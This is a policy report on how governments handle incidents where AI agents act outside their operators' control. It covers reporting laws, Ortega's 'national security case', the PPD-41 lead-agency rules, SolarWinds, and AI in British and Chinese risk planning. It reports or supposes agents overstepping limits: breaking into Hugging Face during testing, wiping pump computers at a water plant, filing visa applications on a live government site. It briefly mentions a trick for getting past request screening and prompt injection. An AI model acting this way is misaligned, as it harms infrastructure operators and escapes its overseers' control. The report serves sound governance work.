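The developer would have to report to Brussels within days but probably not to any American authority, although half the damage was in Ohio. The earliest warning would come from the water company, which might still think on Tuesday morning that a criminal gang had attacked it. The developer has the agent's records and knows whether other copies are doing the same thing, but the American laws in the table don't require it to tell anyone.

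The Code's deadline also depends on whether the disruption was "irreversible", which engineers can't easily judge in two days. The pumps worked again after a week, so it may not have been. A sensible developer would report by Thursday anyway.

If the failure had broken a worker's arm at the Ohio plant, the developer might have to report it under American state laws. That would depend on whether the developer had "lost control" of the agent, which it could dispute. If it had, it would have to report to California by 17 February, and probably to New York by noon on Friday 5 February. If the failure had put people in imminent danger, California's 24-hour limit would apply, and the developer would have to tell an appropriate authority by noon on Wednesday.

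The answer under European law might also be different if the agent had escaped from a test before its release. The Act mainly regulates models that developers place on the European market, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers an unreleased model.

### Ortega's proposal

A developer needs a quick way to decide whether an event is reportable, ideally before anyone gets hurt. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, suggests that developers do much of this thinking before they release a model.

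Under the proposal, a developer first writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer might claim that the model can't help someone without security training break into a power station, and cite an experiment in which novices did no better with the model than without it. After release, the developer must report any event that weakens a claim in the case. If a customer then uses the model to plan an attack on an electrical substation, staff know to report it because it casts doubt on the claim, even if the attack never happens.

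Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. An engineer on night duty may not know what is plausible at a water treatment plant, but should find it easier to compare the event with a written claim.

The developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours, through a phone line or mailbox that officials monitor day and night. The first notice would cover what happened, the effects and what the developer has done so far. The agency would coordinate containment where necessary. In Ortega's example, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to employees of the electricity grid. The developer calls the agency six hours later, and officials warn the grid's operator and give the police what they know about the attacker.

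Once the danger had passed, the agency could also investigate the cause, with access to documents, records and the model itself. It could then require all relevant developers to strengthen their defences. In the grid example, investigators find that the attacker used a new trick to get past the software that screens requests, so the agency requires every developer to test its next model against that trick.

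Ortega takes these ideas from three American industries in which accidents can kill large numbers of people:

| | First notice | Later action |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Airlines notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately | The NTSB investigates, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes new rules. It required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
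| Nuclear power | Plants notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | The commission investigates and changes the rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 it stationed at least two inspectors at every plant |
| Biology | Laboratories notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment | A separate federal programme can inspect laboratories that hold dangerous organisms without warning |

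These industries also report events that harmed nobody. In 2024 a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment building had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign that the reactor would melt down. SB 53 requires almost no reporting of harmless events like this one.

The precedents support quick reporting and strong investigators better than they support the national security case. A nuclear plant must report events on a fixed list, such as the activation of an emergency cooling system, but a developer would write its own claims and could reduce its reporting by claiming as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this problem and suggests that the agency review each case before release and require a broad claim, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

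A broad claim, such as that a chatbot's safeguards are robust, could produce too many reports, because people constantly find new ways around safeguards and each one arguably weakens the claim. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence for later work, along with open models and the government's technical capacity to investigate. The agency would need answers on all of these before opening its phone line.

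Aviation also separates two powers that Ortega gives to one agency. The NTSB finds the cause of an accident, and the FAA makes the rules. Pilots and airlines may speak more freely to an investigator who can't punish them, so an AI incident reporting system might work better with the same separation.

The proposal's largest gap is that it covers only released models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. Since July 2026, these have looked at least as important as the public version.

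### The arguments over mandatory reporting

Supporters of a legal duty want to compel reports from companies that would otherwise keep quiet. On 3 August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI disclosed its own hack without a legal duty, which is some evidence in favour of the voluntary system. But OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare portal, and nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they did not disclose.

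A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that companies will report honestly. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers and lets the public report incidents, so an employee who knows about a hidden incident can report it.

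Duplicate reporting is the best-documented drawback of these laws. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a federal government count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents. Of 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three accepted another agency's form. Companies in three critical infrastructure sectors told congressional auditors that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder (Geller, 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*).

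National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says officials have put "a lot of attention" into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). CIRCIA lets a company skip a report to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time. The exception works only if the agencies agree to share the information, and few appear to have been ready to share it, based on the government's count.

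Companies also worry about how officials will use what they write. Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that in Europe, a company's first filing may become the official record against which regulators judge everything it says later. Since September 2026, a single incident involving medical software can start four separate EU notification deadlines, not counting any duty under the AI Act. Because so much depends on the first filing, lawyers will want to check every sentence, and the result may be late and nearly useless. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July attack has probably made lawyers even more careful.

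The state laws partly address this. California lets a developer amend its report and exempts reports from public records requests. New York lets a developer explain the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident with a model that someone else has modified, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But SB 53's reporting section doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. Barring that use, as the 2015 sharing law does for regulators, would probably make reports more candid. Prosecutors would have to find their evidence elsewhere, but learning about incidents early seems worth that.

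Very short deadlines can also produce bad information. Wiley's *Cyber Proposals Should Reject Impractical Obligations and Victim Shaming* argues that 24 hours is often too little time to establish reliable facts, and that even the Defense Department's 72-hour rule often leads contractors to send preliminary information just to comply. A short notice that everyone understands to be provisional would largely avoid this problem. Aviation has used such notices for decades. An airline's first notice gives the extent of the damage only "so far as is known".

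Healey would resolve the dispute by having governments first decide what they want each report for, then set its deadline and questions to suit that purpose. Healey argues that attempts to harmonise the rules will fail until officials know which decisions a report should inform.

AI incident reports would differ depending on their purpose. Officials need a few basic facts within hours to stop an agent that is still running, and a technical description within a few days to warn other developers. Legislators deciding whether to change the law need a careful account, and would rather wait two months for it to be accurate.

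Under SB 53, one report is meant to serve several of these purposes. The law's opening findings describe timely reporting as a way for the government to respond to emerging threats, but 15 days is far too slow for that. The deadline suits the law's other aim of gathering evidence for future policy, which Singer and colleagues emphasise. California could keep the 15-day deadline for the full report and also require a short notice within a day whenever an agent gets into someone else's systems. The developer in the water company example would then have had to notify someone in its own state by Wednesday.

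## Which agency takes the lead

Once a report arrives, several agencies may have reason to act on it, and somebody has to coordinate them. In the water company example, the company would report to CISA, the FBI might open an investigation, and the developer might call a CAISI tester it already knows. For cyber incidents, President Barack Obama's July 2016 directive, PPD-41, largely settled who coordinates the response. His homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help answer a question companies often asked after an attack, "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*. The government has published no equivalent for AI control incidents, so officials would probably adapt PPD-41.

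### Four lines of effort

PPD-41, the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), has agencies divide the response into "lines of effort" that run at the same time. In a significant incident, each of the government's three lines has its own lead agency, so no one agency is in charge of everything.

| Line of effort | Who leads | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | The Justice Department, through the FBI | Gather evidence, establish who was responsible, find other victims and look for ways to disrupt the attacker |
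| Asset response | The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA | Help the victim protect and repair its systems, and find others with the same weakness |
| Intelligence support | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Combine what the intelligence agencies know about the threat, and identify what they don't know |
| The affected organisation's own response | The victim | Keep operating, tell customers, meet legal duties and answer the press |

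If criminals locked a hospital's computers and demanded a ransom, FBI agents would try to trace the gang while CISA's engineers helped the hospital rebuild its network. ODNI would find out whether a foreign government was protecting the gang. The hospital would decide which patients to send elsewhere. The government normally stays out of this fourth line of effort when the victim is a private company, although the department responsible for the industry tracks the effects.

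A lead agency coordinates the others, but each agency keeps control of its own staff and legal powers. Under the directive's general principles, the first agency to learn of an incident must quickly tell the other relevant agencies, so a company that calls the wrong office should still reach the right one. The principles also say that officials will generally let the victim decide when to tell other affected companies and the public.

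### When an incident is "significant"

The lead-agency rules apply only to "significant" cyber incidents, and most incidents don't qualify. A significant incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Officials can apply the rules before any harm occurs. They can also count related incidents together, so fifty small break-ins by the same group could qualify even if none would alone.

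Federal agencies grade incidents on a separate scale from 0 to 5, which the Obama administration released with the directive. An incident at level 3 or above counts as significant.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Unconfirmed, or of no consequence |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect public safety, security, the economy or the other interests listed above |
| 2 | Medium | May affect them |
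| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on them |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect on them |
| 5 | Emergency | An imminent threat to critical services on a wide scale, to the stability of the national government, or to American lives |

The levels depend on words such as "may" and "likely", so two careful analysts could disagree about the same event. If an agent wiped the pump computers at one Ohio plant and staff then ran the pumps by hand, the incident might rate a 2. If the developer had sold the same agent to forty other water companies, officials would have a good case for a 3 or 4 before a second plant failed. But they would only know about those customers if the developer told them.

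### Forming a coordination group

For a significant incident, officials bring the agencies together in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The White House compared it at the time to the groups that manage incidents with physical effects. Officials form one if any of these things happens:

- Senior National Security Council committees, or a White House body called the Cyber Response Group, order it.
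- Two or more of the agencies that usually sit on the Cyber Response Group ask for it.
- The incident affects infrastructure whose failure, in the judgement of the Secretary of Homeland Security, could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

The second route could be the most useful at night, because the FBI and CISA can start a group without waiting for a White House meeting. The group normally includes the three lead agencies and the departments responsible for the affected industries. It can also bring in companies, state governments and foreign partners.

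The Cyber Response Group handles policy and disputes that the coordination group can't resolve. According to the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), its members generally include senior officials from the Commerce Department, FBI, NSA and CIA. CAISI therefore already has a channel to the group through Commerce, its parent department, although the annex predates CAISI by seven years.

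The annex also requires each regular member to prepare for incidents too large for its normal staff. The agency must have procedures for bringing in extra people, a list of contacts at other agencies, and a trained senior executive to represent it. The coordination group dissolves when the work no longer needs more than one agency. The chair of the Cyber Response Group then holds a review of the coordination group's performance within 30 days.

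### The national plan and its unfinished revision

Obama also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to write a plan for putting these rules into practice. The resulting National Cyber Incident Response Plan of December 2016 describes what federal agencies, states and companies should each do. It is a framework without step-by-step instructions, so a company still needs its own playbook.

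CISA published a draft revision of the 2016 plan for public comment in December 2024. The draft kept the four lines of effort and split the government's work into two phases, detection and response, with the main decisions for each. This would make it easier for outsiders to see when the government has to make a decision. CISA does not appear to have published a final version, so the 2016 plan is apparently still current. The draft predates the federal definition of a control incident by nearly two years.

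### The SolarWinds response

The best-known use of this system came after Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. About 18,000 customers received a tainted update in 2020. The spies then broke further into the networks of a much smaller number of them, including several federal departments.

- **8 December 2020.** FireEye, a security company, announced that hackers had stolen the tools it used to test clients' defences.
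- **13 December.** FireEye revealed that the hackers were spreading through Orion. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected products.
- **16 December.** The FBI, CISA and ODNI announced that they had formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group.
- **5 January 2021.** The three agencies and NSA said the hackers were probably Russian.
- **9 February.** The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that the response was disorganised and lacked a clear leader. The White House answered that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was in charge.
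- **15 April.** The government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions.
- **19 April.** Neuberger announced that the group was standing down.

The division of labour mostly made sense. CISA could tell agencies to disconnect Orion without waiting for the FBI to identify the culprit, and investigators had four months to make their case against Russia. Announcing a group three days after FireEye's revelation was also reasonable for a spying campaign that had been running since at least the spring.

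The senators' complaint points to a weakness in the model. Three agencies with equal standing can each lead their own line of effort well and still leave nobody responsible for the whole response. The White House had to choose someone to take that responsibility, and its choice became clear to the public almost two months into the response.

### Applying the directive to an AI control incident

PPD-41 fits control incidents better than its age would suggest, because its definition of a cyber incident does not require a hacker. An event counts if it happens on or through a computer network and endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, the information on them, or infrastructure they control. The directive also lists malfunction and human error among the dangers to infrastructure. The wiped pump computers would clearly qualify, whether a criminal or a shopping agent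 wiped them. The difficulties arise when each agency tries to do its part.

The FBI would still be useful at the start. Its investigators are well placed to find out whether an attacker took over the agent with a prompt injection, and they could get a court order to seize a server running a copy of the agent. But if nobody hijacked the agent, there is no gang for the FBI to trace or foreign government for the president to sanction. The urgent task is to stop the agent and any copies, and the people who know how to do that work for the developer.

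Those people may also worry about talking to the FBI. On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, told companies that it would "investigate and prosecute" misconduct involving AI, although it would not act as a general regulator (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Unlike a hospital reporting ransomware, which is plainly the victim, a developer that calls the FBI about its own agent could be giving evidence against itself. Its lawyers will probably want to join the call.

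Asset response is the part of PPD-41 that applies most easily to AI incidents. CISA's engineers can help restore a pump controller without knowing why it failed, but they would have more trouble finding the next victim. In a conventional attack, CISA looks for organisations that run the same vulnerable software. In an incident involving an AI agent, CISA would need to know what the agent was trying to do, which passwords it held and who else was using it. The developer has that information, and PPD-41 gives CISA no power to demand it.

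Intelligence support would probably contribute least. Intelligence agencies might discover that a foreign government had steered the agent or stolen a copy of the model, which would change the whole response. Otherwise, the best evidence is in the developer's training and testing records. CAISI's testers could help interpret those records, but the directive has no line of effort for their expertise.

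The fourth line causes the most confusion, because Obama's officials pictured a single organisation that suffers the damage and repairs it. In a control incident, the water company suffers the damage, but the developer's system causes it and the developer has the means to stop it. SolarWinds is a partial precedent, since it was the source of the harmful updates and had to produce the fix. But hackers had attacked SolarWinds too, so its interests were closer to those of its customers.

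It would be better for officials to treat the water company as the affected organisation and invite the developer into the coordination group as a private participant, which the directive allows. If they treated the developer as the affected organisation, they would generally defer to it about when to tell other companies, including those its own agent had harmed. Officials would need the developer's help, but they would also have to check what it told them. For example, if its engineers said that every copy of the agent had stopped, somebody independent should confirm it.

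The directive also does not specify who decides that the agent can run again. For federal systems, the agency that owns the system decides. If the incident affected several agencies or services to the public, that agency first receives a written recommendation from the White House budget office and the agencies leading the threat and asset response. A private developer receives no such recommendation, but under the October 2026 practices a restart should require approval from its executives. A similar written recommendation from CISA and CAISI would give those executives a second opinion and leave the decision with them.

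Some control incidents may fall outside the directive. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that one of Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during tests in 2026. The model had not broken in, and the department said its systems were never compromised. That incident did little harm, but an agent could also use a valid password to order dangerous chemicals or empty a company's bank account while every computer involved worked as designed. PPD-41 lets officials combine a cyber group with one managing physical damage, but only if there is a cyber incident.

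The severity scale has a similar problem. Besides the general definitions, it sorts incidents by the attacker's intended consequence, such as stealing information or causing physical damage. An agent that deletes a database to free up storage may not have intended any consequence on the list. Officials could rely only on the general definitions, which depend on effects.

### Who could claim the lead in late 2026

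As of 5 December 2026 the government had not publicly named a lead agency for AI control incidents. Five bodies have a plausible claim.

| Body | Mandate | Main strength | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Leads asset response in significant cyber incidents | Experience of helping victims | Knows little about how models behave, and is still rebuilding its staff |
| FBI | Leads threat response | Power to investigate, with the courts behind it | The developer may fear prosecution |
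| NSA | Collects foreign signals intelligence, protects sensitive government systems and decides which models count as "covered" | Deep technical skill and knowledge of the most capable models | Its secrecy makes it an awkward contact for a water company |
| CAISI | Industry's contact for testing | Knows the models and their developers | No emergency role and no power to give orders |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advises on AI policy and is designing a reporting process | Direct access to the president and several departments | No statutory authority, and a short timetable |

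CISA's claim to the lead rests on its legal power to issue directives requiring civilian federal agencies to protect their systems, which it used in 2020. A June 2026 executive order also requires the Department of Homeland Security to use such directives to help agencies, states and infrastructure companies get AI security tools, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But CISA can't use them to make a private developer shut down an AI agent. CISA may soon have a permanent director, since President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, in November.

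The Treasury could also want a role. It leads the June order's clearinghouse for software flaws and would be the natural department to handle damage to banks. But it is fairly new to AI, and Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the work.

The Super Intelligence Force is the newest of the five. President Trump announced it on 4 October, after a summer of escapes by AI agents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael help lead it, and that it has no authority from Congress. It therefore has to work through the powers of its members' departments, or through persuasion.

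On 15 October the Force adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The members also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists its three subjects: the security of computer networks and essential services, biological threats and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The last of these could lead to a proper assignment of roles for control incidents, but a report alone would not give people a number to call when one occurs.

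Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is responsible for building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This is the closest thing to a formal designation of a lead agency so far, but it covers receiving reports, and neither Stan nor Gold describes the Force assigning Michael to run a response. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting.

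The October practices instead provide for companies to share information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST, NSA and CISA, as Hoefer notes, while the Force's system covers a wider range of problems with advanced models. A developer whose agent escapes could reasonably report it to all three agencies and the Pentagon without knowing which of them would respond.

Clayton's two roles may matter more than any of these documents. He has been director of national intelligence since 3 August 2026, according to ODNI's *Leadership*. His office leads intelligence support under PPD-41. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late November the White House chose him to also run the Office of the National Cyber Director until the Senate confirms a permanent director. In June, that office had joined in asking OpenAI to restrict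 GPT-5.6.

Clayton holds three jobs and so could settle a dispute between agencies faster than a committee could. But the arrangement is fragile, because one of the jobs is temporary and the Force may not last beyond the winter. ODNI also has no engineers to send to a water plant, and some developers may not want to give their internal records to the head of American intelligence.

The agencies are also giving companies different messages. In mid-November the Force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reporting of serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company, and its account gives conflicting dates for the meeting, so the details may be unreliable. If the account is broadly right, a developer heard in November that the government would be lenient with companies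 that reported incidents, and in December that prosecutors were watching. Both can be true because regulators and prosecutors are different people, but a single lead agency could at least explain how the two messages fit together.

### Extending PPD-41, naming one lead, or choosing by harm

The president could extend PPD-41 without waiting for Congress. A short amendment could state that the directive covers AI control incidents, including those that cause damage outside computer networks. It could also add a line of effort for the developer's side of the incident, which would involve stopping the agents, preserving their records and checking that no copies remain. CAISI would be a sensible lead for this work if it had staff on call. The FBI would take a large role only if the evidence suggested an attacker or a crime.

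The main advantage of amending the directive is familiarity. CISA, the FBI and ODNI have worked in these groups before, and the departments responsible for water, energy and banking already have places in them. The drawback is that an amended directive would still divide the lead between agencies, and the SolarWinds response suggests that this leaves nobody in overall charge. Adding a fifth line would make that problem slightly worse unless the amendment also named an overall leader.

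Naming one lead for all AI incidents would solve that problem. Every developer would know whom to call, and one official would answer to the president for the result. But an AI agency that tried to do everything would need its own investigators, network engineers and experts on water, medicine and finance. More likely, it would borrow them from the agencies that PPD-41 already coordinates. The Super Intelligence Force could be the lead for a few months, but its 120-day timetable makes it a poor permanent emergency contact.

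Britain chooses the lead department mainly by type of harm. Each government department prepares for emergencies in the areas it normally handles and leads the response to them. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, coordinates when several departments must work together. If an AI agent disrupted hospitals, the health department would lead, with technical help from the National Cyber Security Centre and perhaps UK AISI. If it disrupted the power supply, the energy department would lead.

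This system puts people in charge who understand the consequences of an incident. A health official, unlike an AI specialist, knows which hospitals can take extra patients. The system works less well when nobody yet knows what the harm is, or when one AI agent causes trouble in hospitals, banks and power stations at the same time.

Clear written rules can also fail if nobody has rehearsed them. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked computers across the National Health Service in England. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it with local health organisations. Later that year, Britain's National Audit Office found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. A department that has never rehearsed an AI incident could easily have the same problem.

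For the United States, an extended PPD-41 with a single coordinator seems the best of these choices. CISA could take the lead by default for the first day, because it has a duty to help victims and can act before anyone knows the cause. CAISI would send someone who knows the model. Once the type of harm was clear, the relevant department could take over managing the consequences, as in Britain, while a named White House official settled any disputes. The weak point is CISA's capacity, so the agencies should practise a handover before an incident. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed something similar for the Defense Department, with exercises and response plans for crises involving advanced AI.

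### Who investigates afterwards

Leading a response is a different job from finding out why the incident happened. The 30-day review under PPD-41 examines how well the coordination group performed, so it might never explain why an AI agent broke its operator's limits. For that explanation, the public has mostly depended on companies and the outside researchers they invite.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that this is inadequate. Voluntary investigations of the summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, produced useful lessons but were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the break-in, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. A company that chooses its own investigator can also decide how much the investigator sees.

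A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI. It came amid criticism, described by Johnson, that developers rely on a few small research organisations. An official body could hire both model experts and conventional incident investigators. Its reports would be more useful if Congress let it demand records and kept it separate from prosecutors, for the same reasons that apply to aviation accident investigators.

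The history of the Cyber Safety Review Board supports creating such a body by law. President Joe Biden set up the board by executive order after the SolarWinds hack, and its members, a mix of officials and private experts, examined major incidents. It could not compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacks of American telephone companies. A new administration could not so easily end the work of a body created by Congress, though Congress could still abolish it or cut its funding.

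Two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee returned to the subject in early December 2026 with a hearing on responding to cyber incidents that involve AI. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, asked Congress to "shore up our institutions" for what he called a coming storm. His testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), is built around three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage. The outage is relevant because the people who restore a service often start work before anyone knows whether an attacker, an AI agent or an ordinary fault brought it down.

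## AI in national risk registers and resilience plans

Government departments mostly rehearse for emergencies they have been told to expect. In Britain, they learn of these largely from the national risk register, a published list of serious risks to the country, scored by likelihood and impact. The register has included AI since 2023, but as a long-running pressure rather than a possible emergency, so AI has no score of its own and no emergency scenario.

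### How Britain scores a risk

The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that departments and local emergency planners use. Before publication, officials group some of the most sensitive risks together so that outsiders can see roughly how serious they are without learning the details. Officials now update risks on a rolling basis instead of all at once.

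Each risk belongs to a government department. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) describes how the department assesses it:

1. The department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event once officials have discarded the highly unlikely ones. In the current pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill.
2. It estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism, the period is two years because these threats change faster. Analysts estimate a malicious risk from the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.
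3. It scores the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. It then combines these into one impact score.
4. Outside experts challenge the figures. Officials plot the result on a chart, with lines to show how uncertain they are.

| Score | Chance in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
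|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood bands are wide, so a department that estimates a 6% chance when the true figure is 24% will still give the right score. This helps with a new risk like AI, because nobody can estimate the chance of an incident very precisely.

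Officials score only acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous pressures that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life, such as bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. The government argues that probability estimates work less well for chronic risks. It removed them from the classified assessment in 2022 and from the register's main entries in 2023, as Civil Service World's *Climate change dropped from government risk register* describes.

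### AI in each edition since 2023

| Date | Document | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | National Risk Register | A short description beside the chronic risks, with no score |
| January 2025 | National Risk Register | One item in a table of chronic risks |
| July 2025 | Chronic Risks Analysis | A four-page chapter, with no score |
| July 2026 | National Risk Register | Still a chronic risk, but departments must consider how it affects acute ones |

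The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* was the first edition to feature AI, according to Tech Monitor, which also reported accusations that ministers did not know how to respond to the danger. The register acknowledged that AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks, but its two examples were more misinformation and a less competitive economy, neither of which would normally call for an emergency response. It pointed to a coming international summit on AI safety and a planned central team to monitor AI risks. The 2025 edition repeated the examples almost word for word.

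The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. Its AI chapter concentrates on the most capable models and discusses biased decisions, job losses, fraud, disinformation, and AI help for people planning cyberattacks or designing biological weapons. It lists UK AISI's testing among the ways to reduce these risks. It does not discuss an AI system that acts outside its operator's control, so someone planning for an AI control incident would find little to use.

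In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, did not commit to including them. He said the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a separate AI risk register that included such scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department does not appear to have published these scenarios, and hospitals and water companies can't use them for planning without seeing them.

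The current edition of the UK's National Risk Register came out on 14 July 2026 with 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. New entries cover cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. Another new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still lists AI as a chronic risk, and none of the additions it describes is an AI control incident.

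The guide requires departments to show how chronic risks, including AI, could affect the acute risks they own. When the energy department assesses the risk of a cyberattack on the power grid, for example, it has to consider whether AI makes such an attack more likely. This should work reasonably well for criminals who use AI, since the register already has entries for what criminals do, but less well for an AI agent that causes damage without any attacker, because no department owns an entry for that.

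OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month, so officials could hardly have taken that summer's escapes into account. The rolling process would let them add an entry without waiting for a new edition.

Officials could keep the gradual effects of AI in the document on chronic risks and add an AI control incident to the one on acute risks. They already treat climate change this way, with climate change itself on the chronic list and separate acute entries for the floods and heatwaves it worsens.

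### What the acute label changes

An acute risk can have both a scenario and an owner. The pandemic entry has both, and its owner, the health department, must arrange planning, response and recovery under Britain's lead-department system. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials also check whether the country could cope with the worst-case scenarios in its planning assumptions. The 2026 check covered 23 capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team tried to find weaknesses in the assessment.

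Exercises are another benefit. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, brought together departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners over three main days. Britain plans another exercise for 2027, Operation Albiston Shadow, in which ministers and hundreds of officials will practise responding to hostile states that combine methods such as cyberattacks and sabotage. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government has put around £1 billion into health protection as part of its pandemic strategy, and £1.83 billion into a network of biosecurity centres.

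Covid-19 presumably explains most of that money, and many listed risks receive far less. Still, a department with an official scenario is better placed to ask for funds than one without. The scenario also reaches the 38 Local Resilience Forums in England, where emergency services and other local organisations plan together.

For a chronic risk, the government mostly relies on long-term policy. UK AISI's research may well make an incident less likely, which could be more valuable than any emergency plan. But it would not settle who contacts a foreign developer outside working hours, or who asks a data centre to disconnect a customer.

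Britain already plans for the common consequences of emergencies, whatever their cause, and this is the best argument against a separate AI entry. If an AI agent disables a hospital's computers, nurses can switch to paper records as they would after a ransomware attack. These plans cover much of the response, but people planning for power cuts or ordinary ransomware have no reason to include steps for stopping an agent and its copies.

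### China, the United States and the European Union

China has gone further than Britain in treating AI as a possible emergency. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026). Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system for AI.

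Chinese law divides the response to any emergency into four phases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, known as TC260, issued guidelines that apply them to generative AI services:

| Phase | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in preparations before anything goes wrong |
| Monitoring and early warning | Watch the service continuously, with automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of the model |
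| Response and rescue | Act quickly on an emergency it has identified |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess how well it responded |

The guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering. Their main advantage is that they follow the same four phases Chinese officials already use for natural disasters and disease outbreaks, so a provincial official who has dealt with a flood would recognise the procedure even without knowing much about AI.

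Zhang and colleagues find that China's arrangements are still underdeveloped for the worst cases, because its rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to particular precautions if its model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already works somewhat like this, with "yellow lines" that trigger more protection and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

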